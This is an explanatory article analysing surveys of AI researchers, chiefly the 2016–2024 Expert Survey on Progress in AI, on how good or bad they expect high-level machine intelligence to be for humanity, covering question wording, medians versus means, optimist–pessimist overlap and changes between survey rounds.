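# How Good or Bad AI Researchers Expect Advanced AI to Be for Humanity

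## The survey question and how to read its answers

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect advanced AI to do humanity more good than harm in the long run. Many of these optimists also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

Both findings rest mainly on one question, which survey teams have put to AI researchers in slightly different forms since 2012. Respondents divide 100% of probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so the same person can give substantial weight to both good and bad outcomes. When AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, announced the results of its 2023 survey, it reported that few respondents were confident optimists or pessimists and that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". In that survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more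 likely than bad ones, but 48% of those respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

People often repeat a figure like "a 5% chance of extinction" without the question that produced it. This can mislead readers, because the question contains an assumption and leaves several terms undefined, and analysts can summarize thousands of answers as one number in more than one way.

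### Who asks, and who counts as an AI researcher

The five-way format goes back to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They polled four groups, two mainly theoretical and two technical. They gave "existential catastrophe" as an example for the worst category but gave no example for the best.

Since then most of the data has come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A different team asked researchers nearly the same question in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers.

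The ESPAI defines an "AI researcher" as someone who has recently published at a leading venue. For the 2023 round, Grace's team tried to write to everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew only on NeurIPS and ICML. The survey relies mainly on conferences because machine learning researchers publish most of their work there, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and the 2024 round, covered in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had somewhat fewer.

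This rule is clear, and anyone can check it. It includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper as well as the head of a large laboratory, but excludes an engineer who builds commercial systems and never publishes, or an economist who studies automation and publishes elsewhere. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape AI's effects on the world.

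### What the question asks

The question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which the ESPAI defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" rules out a machine that needs a person to guide it. "Every task" rules out a system that outdoes people at all office work but cannot wire a house. "More cheaply" rules out a robot surgeon that operates better than any human but costs ten times as much.

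Respondents should also ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and "think feasibility, not adoption". This means HLMI exists once machines could do all this work, even if nobody has yet used them for it. Because the definition describes only a capability, respondents judging HLMI's effects have to guess how widely people would use it, who would own it and what laws would govern it.

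In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave most of their respondents a less demanding definition of "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Expected impact did not differ significantly between respondents who saw this definition and those who saw the stricter one, which suggests that respondents react more to the general idea of very capable AI than to the exact definition.

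The survey asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run. They answer by giving a probability to each of five kinds of impact: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The middle three have no examples. The five numbers must add up to 100.

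### What it fixes and what it leaves open

The most important thing to notice is the assumption. A respondent who writes 10% beside "extremely bad" has not given a 10% chance that AI will bring about an extremely bad outcome. The 10% holds *if* HLMI comes to exist. In the notation of probability theory, the survey asks for P(extremely bad | HLMI), and the chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly is

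P(HLMI and extremely bad) = P(HLMI) × P(extremely bad | HLMI).

If a respondent thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist and gives 10% to the worst category, they believe there is a 6% chance of reaching that outcome through HLMI. If they were certain that HLMI would eventually exist, that chance would be the full 10%. Respondents as a group did not consider the assumption that HLMI will exist far-fetched. Grace and colleagues pooled the 2023 forecasts and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

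The condition also excludes some dangers from the answer. A researcher might worry most that a much weaker AI will help terrorists build a virus, long before any machine can do every job. If that catastrophe prevented HLMI from ever being built, the question would not cover it. Nor would it cover a nuclear war in the 2030s that ended AI research. A researcher could therefore give "extremely bad" a low probability and still be quite pessimistic about the period before HLMI.

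The question sets no time frame for "in the long run," so one respondent may picture the first fifty years after HLMI and another the next ten thousand. This can change the answer a lot. A researcher who expects two decades of mass unemployment and then centuries of plenty would probably call the overall outcome good, while a colleague with the same expectations but a shorter horizon would call it bad.

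The question also asks about the "overall" impact on humanity as a whole, so respondents have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. The survey gives no rule for doing this. If HLMI made a tenth of the world extremely rich and everyone else a little poorer, a respondent who cares mostly about total wealth would judge the outcome differently from one who cares mostly about equality. The question does not clearly cover effects on animals or on AI systems themselves.

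The survey also does not define "good", the boundary between "on balance good" and "extremely good", or the baseline for comparison. The impact of HLMI is presumably the difference from a world without it, but some respondents may compare the future with today instead. AI Impacts concedes that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind for the bottom category.

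Two researchers can give identical numbers and mean different things by them, and two who give different numbers may expect the same future. Some of this ambiguity is hard to avoid in a question about humanity's whole future. Broad patterns, such as whether good or bad outcomes get more probability and whether the worst category gets a trivial or substantial share, therefore deserve more trust than a difference of two or three percentage points.

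### Net optimists and net pessimists

The simplest way to sort the answers is to compare the total probability each respondent gives to the two good outcomes with the total for the two bad ones, leaving out the neutral category. A *net optimist* gives more to the good outcomes, and a *net pessimist* gives more to the bad ones. A respondent whose two totals are equal is neither.

The table shows three invented respondents. A is a net optimist who puts 65% on good outcomes and 15% on bad ones, but still gives 5% to the worst outcome. B is a net pessimist who puts 25% on good outcomes and 60% on bad ones, but still sees a 10% chance that things go extremely well. C is an optimist with no reservations.

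| Outcome | A | B | C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 37% |
| On balance good | 45% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

"Net optimist" means only that a respondent gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. It doesn't reflect how good or bad those outcomes are, so a respondent who gave 51% to "on balance good" and 49% to "extremely bad" would be a net optimist.

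Zhang and colleagues take some account of this by scoring the five outcomes from +2 down to −2 and weighting each score by its probability. On that scale A gets +0.65 and B gets −0.50, while the respondent with the 51–49 split gets −0.47, almost as low as B. But the scale assumes that human extinction is exactly twice as bad as an outcome that is merely bad on balance, which the respondents never agreed to.

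### Medians, means and threshold shares

Reports of these surveys use three summary figures. The *median* is the middle probability when all the answers for an outcome are sorted from lowest to highest. The *mean* is the average. A *threshold share* is the percentage of respondents at or above some cut-off, most often 10%. From the same set of 2023 answers for "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues report a median of 5%, a mean of 9% and a 38% share giving at least 10%.

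The mean, the median and the share giving at least 10% differ because each responds to different changes in the answers. In the table's bottom category, the answers are 0%, 5% and 25%. If B's answer rose from 25% to 60%, the mean would jump from 10% to about 22%, while the median would stay at 5% and the share giving at least 10% would stay at one in three. If instead A's answer rose from 5% to 10%, the median would double and the share would rise to two in three, but the mean would rise only to about 12%. The median therefore shows what the middle researcher thinks, but not how worried the most worried people are. The mean reflects their answers, but a few extreme ones can change it a lot.

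The share of respondents who gave "at least 10%" can be much larger than the share who gave "more than 10%", because people like round numbers and many may answer exactly 10. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results in different parts of their paper. "At least 10%" is probably the right reading, since their chart of the shares specifies 10% or higher.

The median is also the figure readers most often misread. A median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, so at least half of the respondents give it 5% or more. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains, the figure does not mean that 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

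Finally, medians for separate outcomes need not add up to 100%. In 2019 the median answers, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. They sum to 75%, even though the survey software made each respondent's five numbers add up to 100%. This can happen because Zhang and colleagues took the median for each outcome separately, and the middle answer may come from a different respondent each time. The table shows the same effect on a small scale, with medians that sum to 65% and match no respondent's set of answers. Means do add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

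A row of medians therefore doesn't represent one typical researcher's forecast, and adding two medians doesn't give the median of the combined outcomes. In the table, the medians for the two good outcomes sum to 35%, but A, B and C give those outcomes totals of 65%, 25% and 95%, which have a median of 65%. An analyst needs the individual answers to count net optimists.

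## How researchers divided their probability in 2023

In October 2023, 2,704 researchers each divided 100% probability among the five outcomes, giving the largest set of individual answers to this question. Grace and colleagues used these answers to count net optimists and net pessimists, and to see how many in each group also took the opposite extreme seriously.

### How the team collected the answers

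The team gathered about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It invited a pilot group on 11 October and everyone else on 15 October, and eventually offered every participant $50 or an equivalent charity donation. The survey took about 16 minutes. When it closed on 24 October, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, about 15% of those with a working address.

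ChatGPT had appeared less than a year before the survey, and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI had come out earlier in 2023. Many respondents had probably already met arguments about AI catastrophe.

To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. For example, only 1,345 people rated how much concern various AI dangers deserve. The five-outcome question went to everyone, and it was the only one respondents could not skip. The 74 people with no recorded answer presumably gave up before they reached it. Because the question was compulsory, a researcher with no view on humanity's long-run future had to make up five numbers or leave the survey, and readers of the results can't tell made-up answers from considered ones.

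The five-outcome results are plain counts and averages of the numbers people entered. The survey form rejected invalid answers to this question, so the team discarded none. On the questions about when AI would reach various milestones, however, the team discarded answers from 206 people who gave a milestone a lower chance of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible. It then fitted a curve to each remaining answer.

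### The averages

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the median and the mean for each outcome.

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

On average, respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes, 27% to the two bad ones and 21% to the neutral one, so good outcomes got about twice as much probability as bad ones. On the scale from +2 to −2 that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019, the 2023 means work out at

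2 × 0.23 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 2 × 0.09 = +0.39,

which is a little under halfway from neutral to "on balance good". That is a mild sort of optimism. No single outcome has a mean above 30%, and the neutral outcome, which gets little attention in public debate about AI, has a larger share than either of the bad ones.

The mean and median are close for the three middle outcomes but far apart for "extremely good", where the median is 10% and the mean is 23%. At least half of the respondents gave that outcome 10% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 36%. The same calculation for "extremely bad" gives an average of at least 13% in the upper half. A minority of respondents therefore gave each extreme outcome a much higher probability than the median respondent did, and the difference was larger for "extremely good".

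The published threshold shares add detail about the worst outcome. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%, that 37.8% gave it at least 10% and that one in ten gave it at least 25%. Subtraction sorts the respondents into four groups:

| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
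| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

The most worried tenth of researchers each gave 25% or more, so they account for at least 2.5 of the 9 percentage points in the mean, or over a quarter. Their answers do not explain the whole result, because the median would still be about 5% if they had all written 10% instead.

### Hope and worry in the same person

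Averages cannot show whether individual researchers have mixed expectations. Suppose 23% of respondents had assigned all their probability to "extremely good", 9% had assigned all of theirs to "extremely bad", and the rest had assigned theirs only to the three middle outcomes. The means for the two extreme outcomes would match those in the table, yet no respondent would have given any probability to both.

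Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. That figure would include respondents who entered 1% for "extremely bad" only out of caution, so a 5% threshold is a stricter test. 48% of net optimists gave at least 5% to "extremely bad", and 59% of net pessimists gave at least 5% to "extremely good".

A larger share of pessimists than optimists gave the opposite extreme at least 5% (59% against 48%), but this may reflect the greater popularity of "extremely good" among all respondents rather than more open minds among pessimists. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, so at least half of all respondents gave it 10% or more, and an even larger share must have given it 5% or more. The pessimists' 59% may well be below that share. The optimists' 48% is below the 58% of all respondents who gave "extremely bad" at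 least 5%. Each camp probably gave the opposite extreme less weight than respondents in general did, but a large part of each camp still gave it at least 5%.

Grace and colleagues plotted a random 800 of the individual answers side by side. Each thin vertical bar represents one person and has five segments, whose heights show the probability that person gave to each outcome and add up to 100%. For example, a bar with a thick segment for "extremely good" and a visible one for "extremely bad" represents a researcher who is hopeful but has a serious worry. The bars are sorted by overall optimism, which the team measured with a weighted sum of each person's five probabilities, and they range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

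Ranking respondents by a single score loses some information. On the +2 to −2 scale, a respondent who is certain that the outcome will be neutral scores zero, and so does one who gives a 50% chance to "extremely good" and a 50% chance to "extremely bad". They would appear next to each other in a chart ordered this way, although the first expects HLMI to change little for humanity and the second expects it to transform or destroy humanity. Grace and colleagues make the general point in the preprint that a single axis from optimism to pessimism is too simple for these views.

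They also conclude that answers would not vary this much if there were strong evidence, understood by all experts, that catastrophe was either certain or implausible. That seems right, but the spread may also have other causes, such as different ideas of what "extremely bad" covers or hurried answers to a compulsory question.

### Working out the overlap

The published shares make it possible to calculate how many of the researchers who worry about catastrophe are optimists overall. The preprint gives them to one decimal place: 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, and 48.4% of those gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. As a share of all respondents, that is

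0.683 × 0.484 = 0.331, or about 33%.

In the whole sample, 57.8% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Taking away the optimists' 33.1 points leaves 24.7 points, which must come from the 31.7% of respondents who were not net optimists. Within that group the share is

24.7 ÷ 31.7 = 0.78, or about 78%.

The complete breakdown, in percentages of all respondents, is as follows.

| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Net optimists | Everyone else | All |
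|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| Under 5% | 35% | 7% | 42% |
| All | 68% | 32% | 100% |

The table's columns show that outlook matters a good deal. Of the net optimists, 48% were in the top row, compared with 78% of everyone else. If outlook had made no difference, both figures would have been 58%.

Most researchers who saw a real risk of catastrophe still thought that HLMI would probably do more good than harm. Of the majority who gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance, 57% were net optimists (33.1 out of 57.8).

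The smallest group is the 7% who were not net optimists but gave "extremely bad" a probability below 5%. Some of them presumably expect HLMI to make life somewhat worse, but not catastrophically so, and others may have put nearly all their probability on "neutral".

Grace and colleagues do not split the answers by outlook at the 10% threshold, but a similar calculation gives limits for net optimists. Of all respondents, 37.8% gave "extremely bad" at least 10%. Only 24.7% of respondents were not net optimists and gave it even 5%, so at least 13.1% of respondents must have been net optimists who gave it 10% or more. This means that at least 19% of net optimists, and at most 48%, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

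The 78% is calculated from figures rounded to decimals, so the true value could be anywhere from about 77.7% to 78.4%. Using the whole numbers in the published abstract and text (68%, 48% and 58%) gives 79%, and rounding then means the true value could be anywhere from 76% to 82%.

Ties are a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues do not report how many people gave equal totals to the good and bad outcomes, for example by putting all 100% on "neutral". The "Everyone else" column therefore combines these people with net pessimists, and its 78% figure covers both groups.

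If, for example, 5% of all respondents tied, 26.7% would be net pessimists. The share of those pessimists who gave "extremely bad" at least 5% would be 74% if every tied respondent also did, and 93% if none did. Tied respondents who put everything on "neutral" gave "extremely bad" 0%, so the true figure for pessimists could easily be above 78%. Ties don't affect the 33% for worried optimists, which uses only the optimists' answers.

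### How firm the figures are

With 2,704 answers, chance variation is small. If the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for the 58% who gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, a little over 2 points for the 48% of optimists, and at least 3 points for the 59% of pessimists, who were a much smaller group. These margins don't account for any difference between researchers who responded and those who did not, which could be larger.

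The small margins also don't measure how much researchers agree with each other. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) criticises the survey's earlier charts because a casual reader could mistake the narrow band around the average forecast for the range of expert opinion. The band showed how precisely the team had measured the average. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the answers instead, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

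The published shares for "extremely bad" give a rough range for the middle half of respondents. The 25th percentile must be below 5%, because 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. The 75th must be between 10% and 25%, because 38% gave at least 10% but only about one in ten gave at least 25%. This range describes expert opinion better than a single figure of 9% with a margin of error of less than a point.

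Adamczewski's report is the reanalysis that survey co-author Ben Weinstein-Raun announced in December 2024 in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It covers only the timing questions and deliberately leaves out the one about good and bad outcomes, so it neither confirms nor corrects the figures in this section. It does make the data easier to check. The original analysis relied on notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order, and Adamczewski replaced them with tested code that anyone can use. Grace and colleagues have also posted the anonymised answers online, so another researcher could count the ties.

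The report's argument that the ordinary mean barely reflects the difference between a small probability and a tiny one also applies to the five outcomes. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, and the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, a tenfold change, the mean only drops to 5.05%. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability *p* is converted into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of all *n* forecasters are multiplied together. The *n*th root of the product is then converted back to a probability. In the same example, this mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

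By that method, the average for "extremely bad" would probably be well below 9%. But the method fails if anyone answers zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, and 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extremes. The choice between the methods also depends on whether a researcher who writes 0.1% means one in a thousand or just "very unlikely". The mean of 9% is best read as a figure that depends heavily on the answers of worried researchers and is barely affected by differences among the unworried.

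The question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point, but respondents disagreed widely about when. Adamczewski pooled the answers about HLMI with the answers to a very similar question about automating every occupation, and took medians instead of means. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The researchers who divided their 100% therefore ranged from people who expected the technology within their own careers to people who hardly expected to see it.

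### Differences between groups

Grace and colleagues compared the median answers of researchers in industry and academia, and of researchers who earned their undergraduate degrees in different parts of the world.

| Median for | Industry | Academia | Degree in Asia | Degree in North America | Degree elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
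| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics, but their median probability for the worst outcome was no lower. The medians therefore provide no evidence that people who earn their living from building AI played down that outcome.

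As a group, researchers with degrees from Asia seem to have been both more hopeful and more worried than those with degrees from North America. They gave more probability to both good outcomes and less to "on balance bad", but their median for "extremely bad" was the same. When asked directly about extinction, they gave a higher median answer, 10% against 5%.

The subgroups may differ more than the identical 5% medians in the bottom row suggest. In the full sample, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. That share could be 49% in some subgroup, and the subgroup's median could still be 5%. The medians do show that there was no subgroup in which most people gave 10% or more.

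For seniority, Grace and colleagues instead report the percentage of researchers who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. This hardly varies with citations. It is 62% for researchers with at least 100 citations, 59% for those with at least 1,000 and 56% for those with at least 10,000, compared with 58% for everyone. It varies more with time in the field, falling from 54% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty.

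The team concludes that seniority had little effect. That is fair for citations, but worry declines steadily with years of experience. The figures probably understate this decline because the groups overlap. Everyone with twenty years in a field is also counted among those with five, so the two figures are closer than they would be for separate groups. Still, almost half of the most experienced researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

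Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, in both directions. Grace and colleagues give no figures for this, and the finding appears to rest on a random sample of 369 respondents whose gender the team judged from public information. Only about one in ten, a few dozen people, were women, so this is weak evidence at most. In the same analysis, most other personal characteristics had no statistically significant link with the answers.

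The paper reports contradictory results for respondents who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. One table gives them a median of 5% for "extremely bad", the same as respondents who had thought less. In another, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave that outcome more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. The 71% figure would put that group's median above 10%, not at 5%.

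The 71% is also hard to fit with the survey as a whole. If it were right, the two groups together would contain about 1,000 people who gave more than 10%. Only about 1,020 of all respondents gave 10% or more, which would leave only about 20 among the other 970. That table almost certainly contains an error, although Grace and colleagues cite it as evidence that people who had thought more about AI risks were more worried.

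There may still be a weaker link. On the direct questions about extinction, the median was 9% for those who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that even a solid link would not show whether thinking about the subject makes researchers more worried or worried researchers think about it more.

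## How the answers changed between surveys

The 2023 answers belong to a series that began in 2012. On average, researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% probability in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. The average probability they gave an extremely good outcome fell slightly over the same period.

Each survey drew a separate sample of researchers, so a difference between two surveys does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

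### Five surveys side by side

Each pair of numbers in the table is the mean followed by the median, in per cent. A dash marks an unreported figure.

| Survey dates | People invited | Answers | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 | Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17 / – | 24 / – | 23 / – | 17 / – | 18 / – |
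| Dec 2012 | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 28 / – | 25 / – | 12 / – | 12 / – | 24 / – |
| Apr 2013 | Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 31 / – | 30 / – | 20 / – | 13 / – | 6 / – |
| May 2013 | The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 20 / – | 40 / – | 19 / – | 13 / – | 8 / – |
| 2012–13 | All four groups together | 170 | 24 / – | 28 / – | 17 / – | 13 / – | 18 / – |
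| May–June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 355 | 27 / 20 | 30 / 25 | 20 / 20 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sept 2019–Mar 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, plus the 2016 respondents | 373 | – / 20 | – / 27 | 18 / 16 | 16 / 10 | 7 / 2 |
| June–Aug 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 559 | 24 / 10 | 26 / 20 | 18 / 15 | 17 / 10 | 14 / 5 |
| Oct 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,704 | 23 / 10 | 29 / 25 | 21 / 20 | 18 / 15 | 9 / 5 |

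The figures for 2012–13 come from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 medians, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the 2016 means and the 2022 results. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) counted 355 answers to this question in 2016, three more than the number of respondents reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* For 2019, Zhang and colleagues give means for only three outcomes. These add up to 41%, so the means for the two good outcomes must total about 59%.

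### Why the first survey stands apart

The 18% mean for "extremely bad" in 2012–13 is the highest in the series, mostly because of who answered. People who had attended the three conferences gave 115 of the 170 answers. Their mean was about 22%, weighted by group size, compared with about 7% for the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors together.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences, one of which was about the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like abilities. Conference participants were also more likely to reply. About half of the philosophy group and 65% of the AGI group did, compared with 29% of the highly cited authors and 10% of the Greek association.

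*Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes the gap as between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but also says that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Enthusiasm for AGI does not explain the gap either, because many in the philosophy group were sceptical of bold claims about AI progress, and the group still gave the worst outcome a probability of 18%.

The question was also different. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Their example of an extremely bad outcome, "existential catastrophe", covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, not only extinction. Just before this question, respondents had estimated how long after HLMI it would take machines to greatly surpass every human in most professions, which may have made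 them think of dramatic outcomes.

The 7% from the Greek and highly cited researchers is close to the 9% mean in 2016. It comes from only 55 answers, but it suggests that the apparent fall from 18% to 9% came more from surveying different people than from any change of opinion in the field.

### What moved between 2016 and 2023

The later surveys are easier to compare because their respondents had all published at major machine learning conferences. The next table shows the sum of the means for the two good outcomes and for the two bad ones, the score from +2 to −2 that Zhang and colleagues introduced, and how many people gave the worst outcome a high probability.

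| Measure | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for both good outcomes | 57% | 59% | 50% | 52% |
| Mean for both bad outcomes | 23% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Score from +2 to −2 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | – | 48% | 38% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 50% | 3% | – | 9% | – |

Respondents in 2022 were clearly more pessimistic than those in 2016 and 2019, and respondents in 2023 fell in between. In every survey, respondents gave good outcomes much more probability than bad ones.

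The 2022 answers were also the most divided. A quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of zero, while nearly half gave it at least 10%. AI Impacts called the growth of the group who gave it at least 50% the most notable change since 2016. This group contributed at least 1.5 points of the 9% mean in 2016 and at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean in 2022. If the group's average answer was the same in both years, its growth accounts for at least 3 points of the 5-point rise in the mean.

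From 2022 to 2023, the probability researchers assigned shifted from the extreme outcomes to the three middle ones. Grace and colleagues call the shift slight, which fits the one-point fall in the mean for "extremely good" but not the fall of about a third in the mean for "extremely bad". The medians for the three middle outcomes each rose by 5 points.

Despite the year-by-year changes, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in both 2016 and 2023. The mean for "extremely good" fell by 4 percentage points, "on balance bad" rose by 4, and the other two outcomes each changed by one point. Overall, respondents were slightly less optimistic in 2023 than in 2016.

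### Why the mean and the median can move separately

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the medians alone don't show how the answers changed. Suppose five researchers give "extremely bad" probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the 50% answer drops to 25%, the mean falls to 9%, but the median stays at 5% because the middle answer is the same.

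The median can also change more than the mean. Suppose five researchers give "extremely good" probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 20% and the mean is 27%. If the middle researcher changes their answer from 20% to 10%, the median halves to 10%, but the mean only falls to 25%.

The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. The median probably fell more because people tend to answer in round numbers, so it can jump from one round number to the next when a fairly small share of answers change. The 2019 median was still 20%, so the drop came between that survey and the summer of 2022.

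In 2022, about 268 of the 559 people who answered gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance. If about a dozen more of them had done so, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was far lower, yet the median was still 5%. Grace and colleagues also found unchanged medians, 5% and 10%, on two direct questions about human extinction that they asked in both years. Those medians are weak evidence that opinion did not change, because a median can stay the same even when many answers change.

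### What could explain the changes

The largest changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10% fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023. The share who gave it at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 (about 11 people) to 9% in 2022 (about 50 people). If each survey's respondents were a random sample, the margins of error for these changes would be about 4.5 and 3 points, respectively.

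The 2019 result is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested the rise in the overall score from 0.52 to 0.59 and got a *p*-value of 0.08, which means that a difference at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if the two populations held the same views. The new definition of HLMI may also have contributed. The score was about 0.63 among respondents who saw the easier definition and about 0.48, slightly below the 2016 figure, among those who saw the original. That difference was not statistically significant either, and the two definitions went to different groups. The 2% median for "extremely bad" is therefore poor evidence that researchers became less worried between 2016 and 2019 and then more worried again.

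#### New venues

The 2023 survey added authors from four more venues, who might have been less worried than those at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues report that the 58% of participants who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. The detailed comparison in their paper covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, so it does not directly test whether the five-outcome answers were also similar.

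If 48% of the NeurIPS and ICML authors still gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, as in 2022, then by a rough calculation only about 24% of the other participants could have done so for the overall share to fall to 38%. The other participants' mean for that outcome would have had to be about 2%, compared with 14% for the NeurIPS and ICML authors. Differences that large are hard to reconcile with "very similar opinions", so the new venues can explain at most a small part of the fall.

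#### People who gave up partway

A change in who finished the survey could explain more. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 people who started the survey answered this question, so about a quarter are missing, compared with 3% in 2023. If people with little interest in AI's long-run effects were more likely to quit, the 2022 answers would overrepresent those with strong views.

Nobody knows how the 179 missing people would have answered. In the most extreme case, if all of them had given "extremely bad" less than 10%, the 2022 share giving at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, and the fall in 2023 would disappear. If they had been half as likely as the others to give at least 10%, the share would have been 42%, and more than half of the fall would disappear.

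However, this cannot explain why the figures were higher in 2022 than in 2016. Grace notes that three-quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached the question, almost the same proportion as in 2022. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023, with unknown effects on the answers.

#### ChatGPT and the public debate

The rise in worry came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as the 2022 survey had closed on 3 August. The mean for "extremely bad" had fallen by October 2023, which suggests that ChatGPT's release and the public debate that followed did not frighten researchers. As the mean fell, the year by which the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, according to Grace and colleagues.

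In 2022, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% said so. This is some evidence that the public alarm did not make researchers more dismissive of the risks overall, though it may have had that effect on some.

Respondents in 2023 gave catastrophe a lower probability than those in 2022, but about the same share wanted society to give safety research more priority. That share was 49% in 2016, about 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

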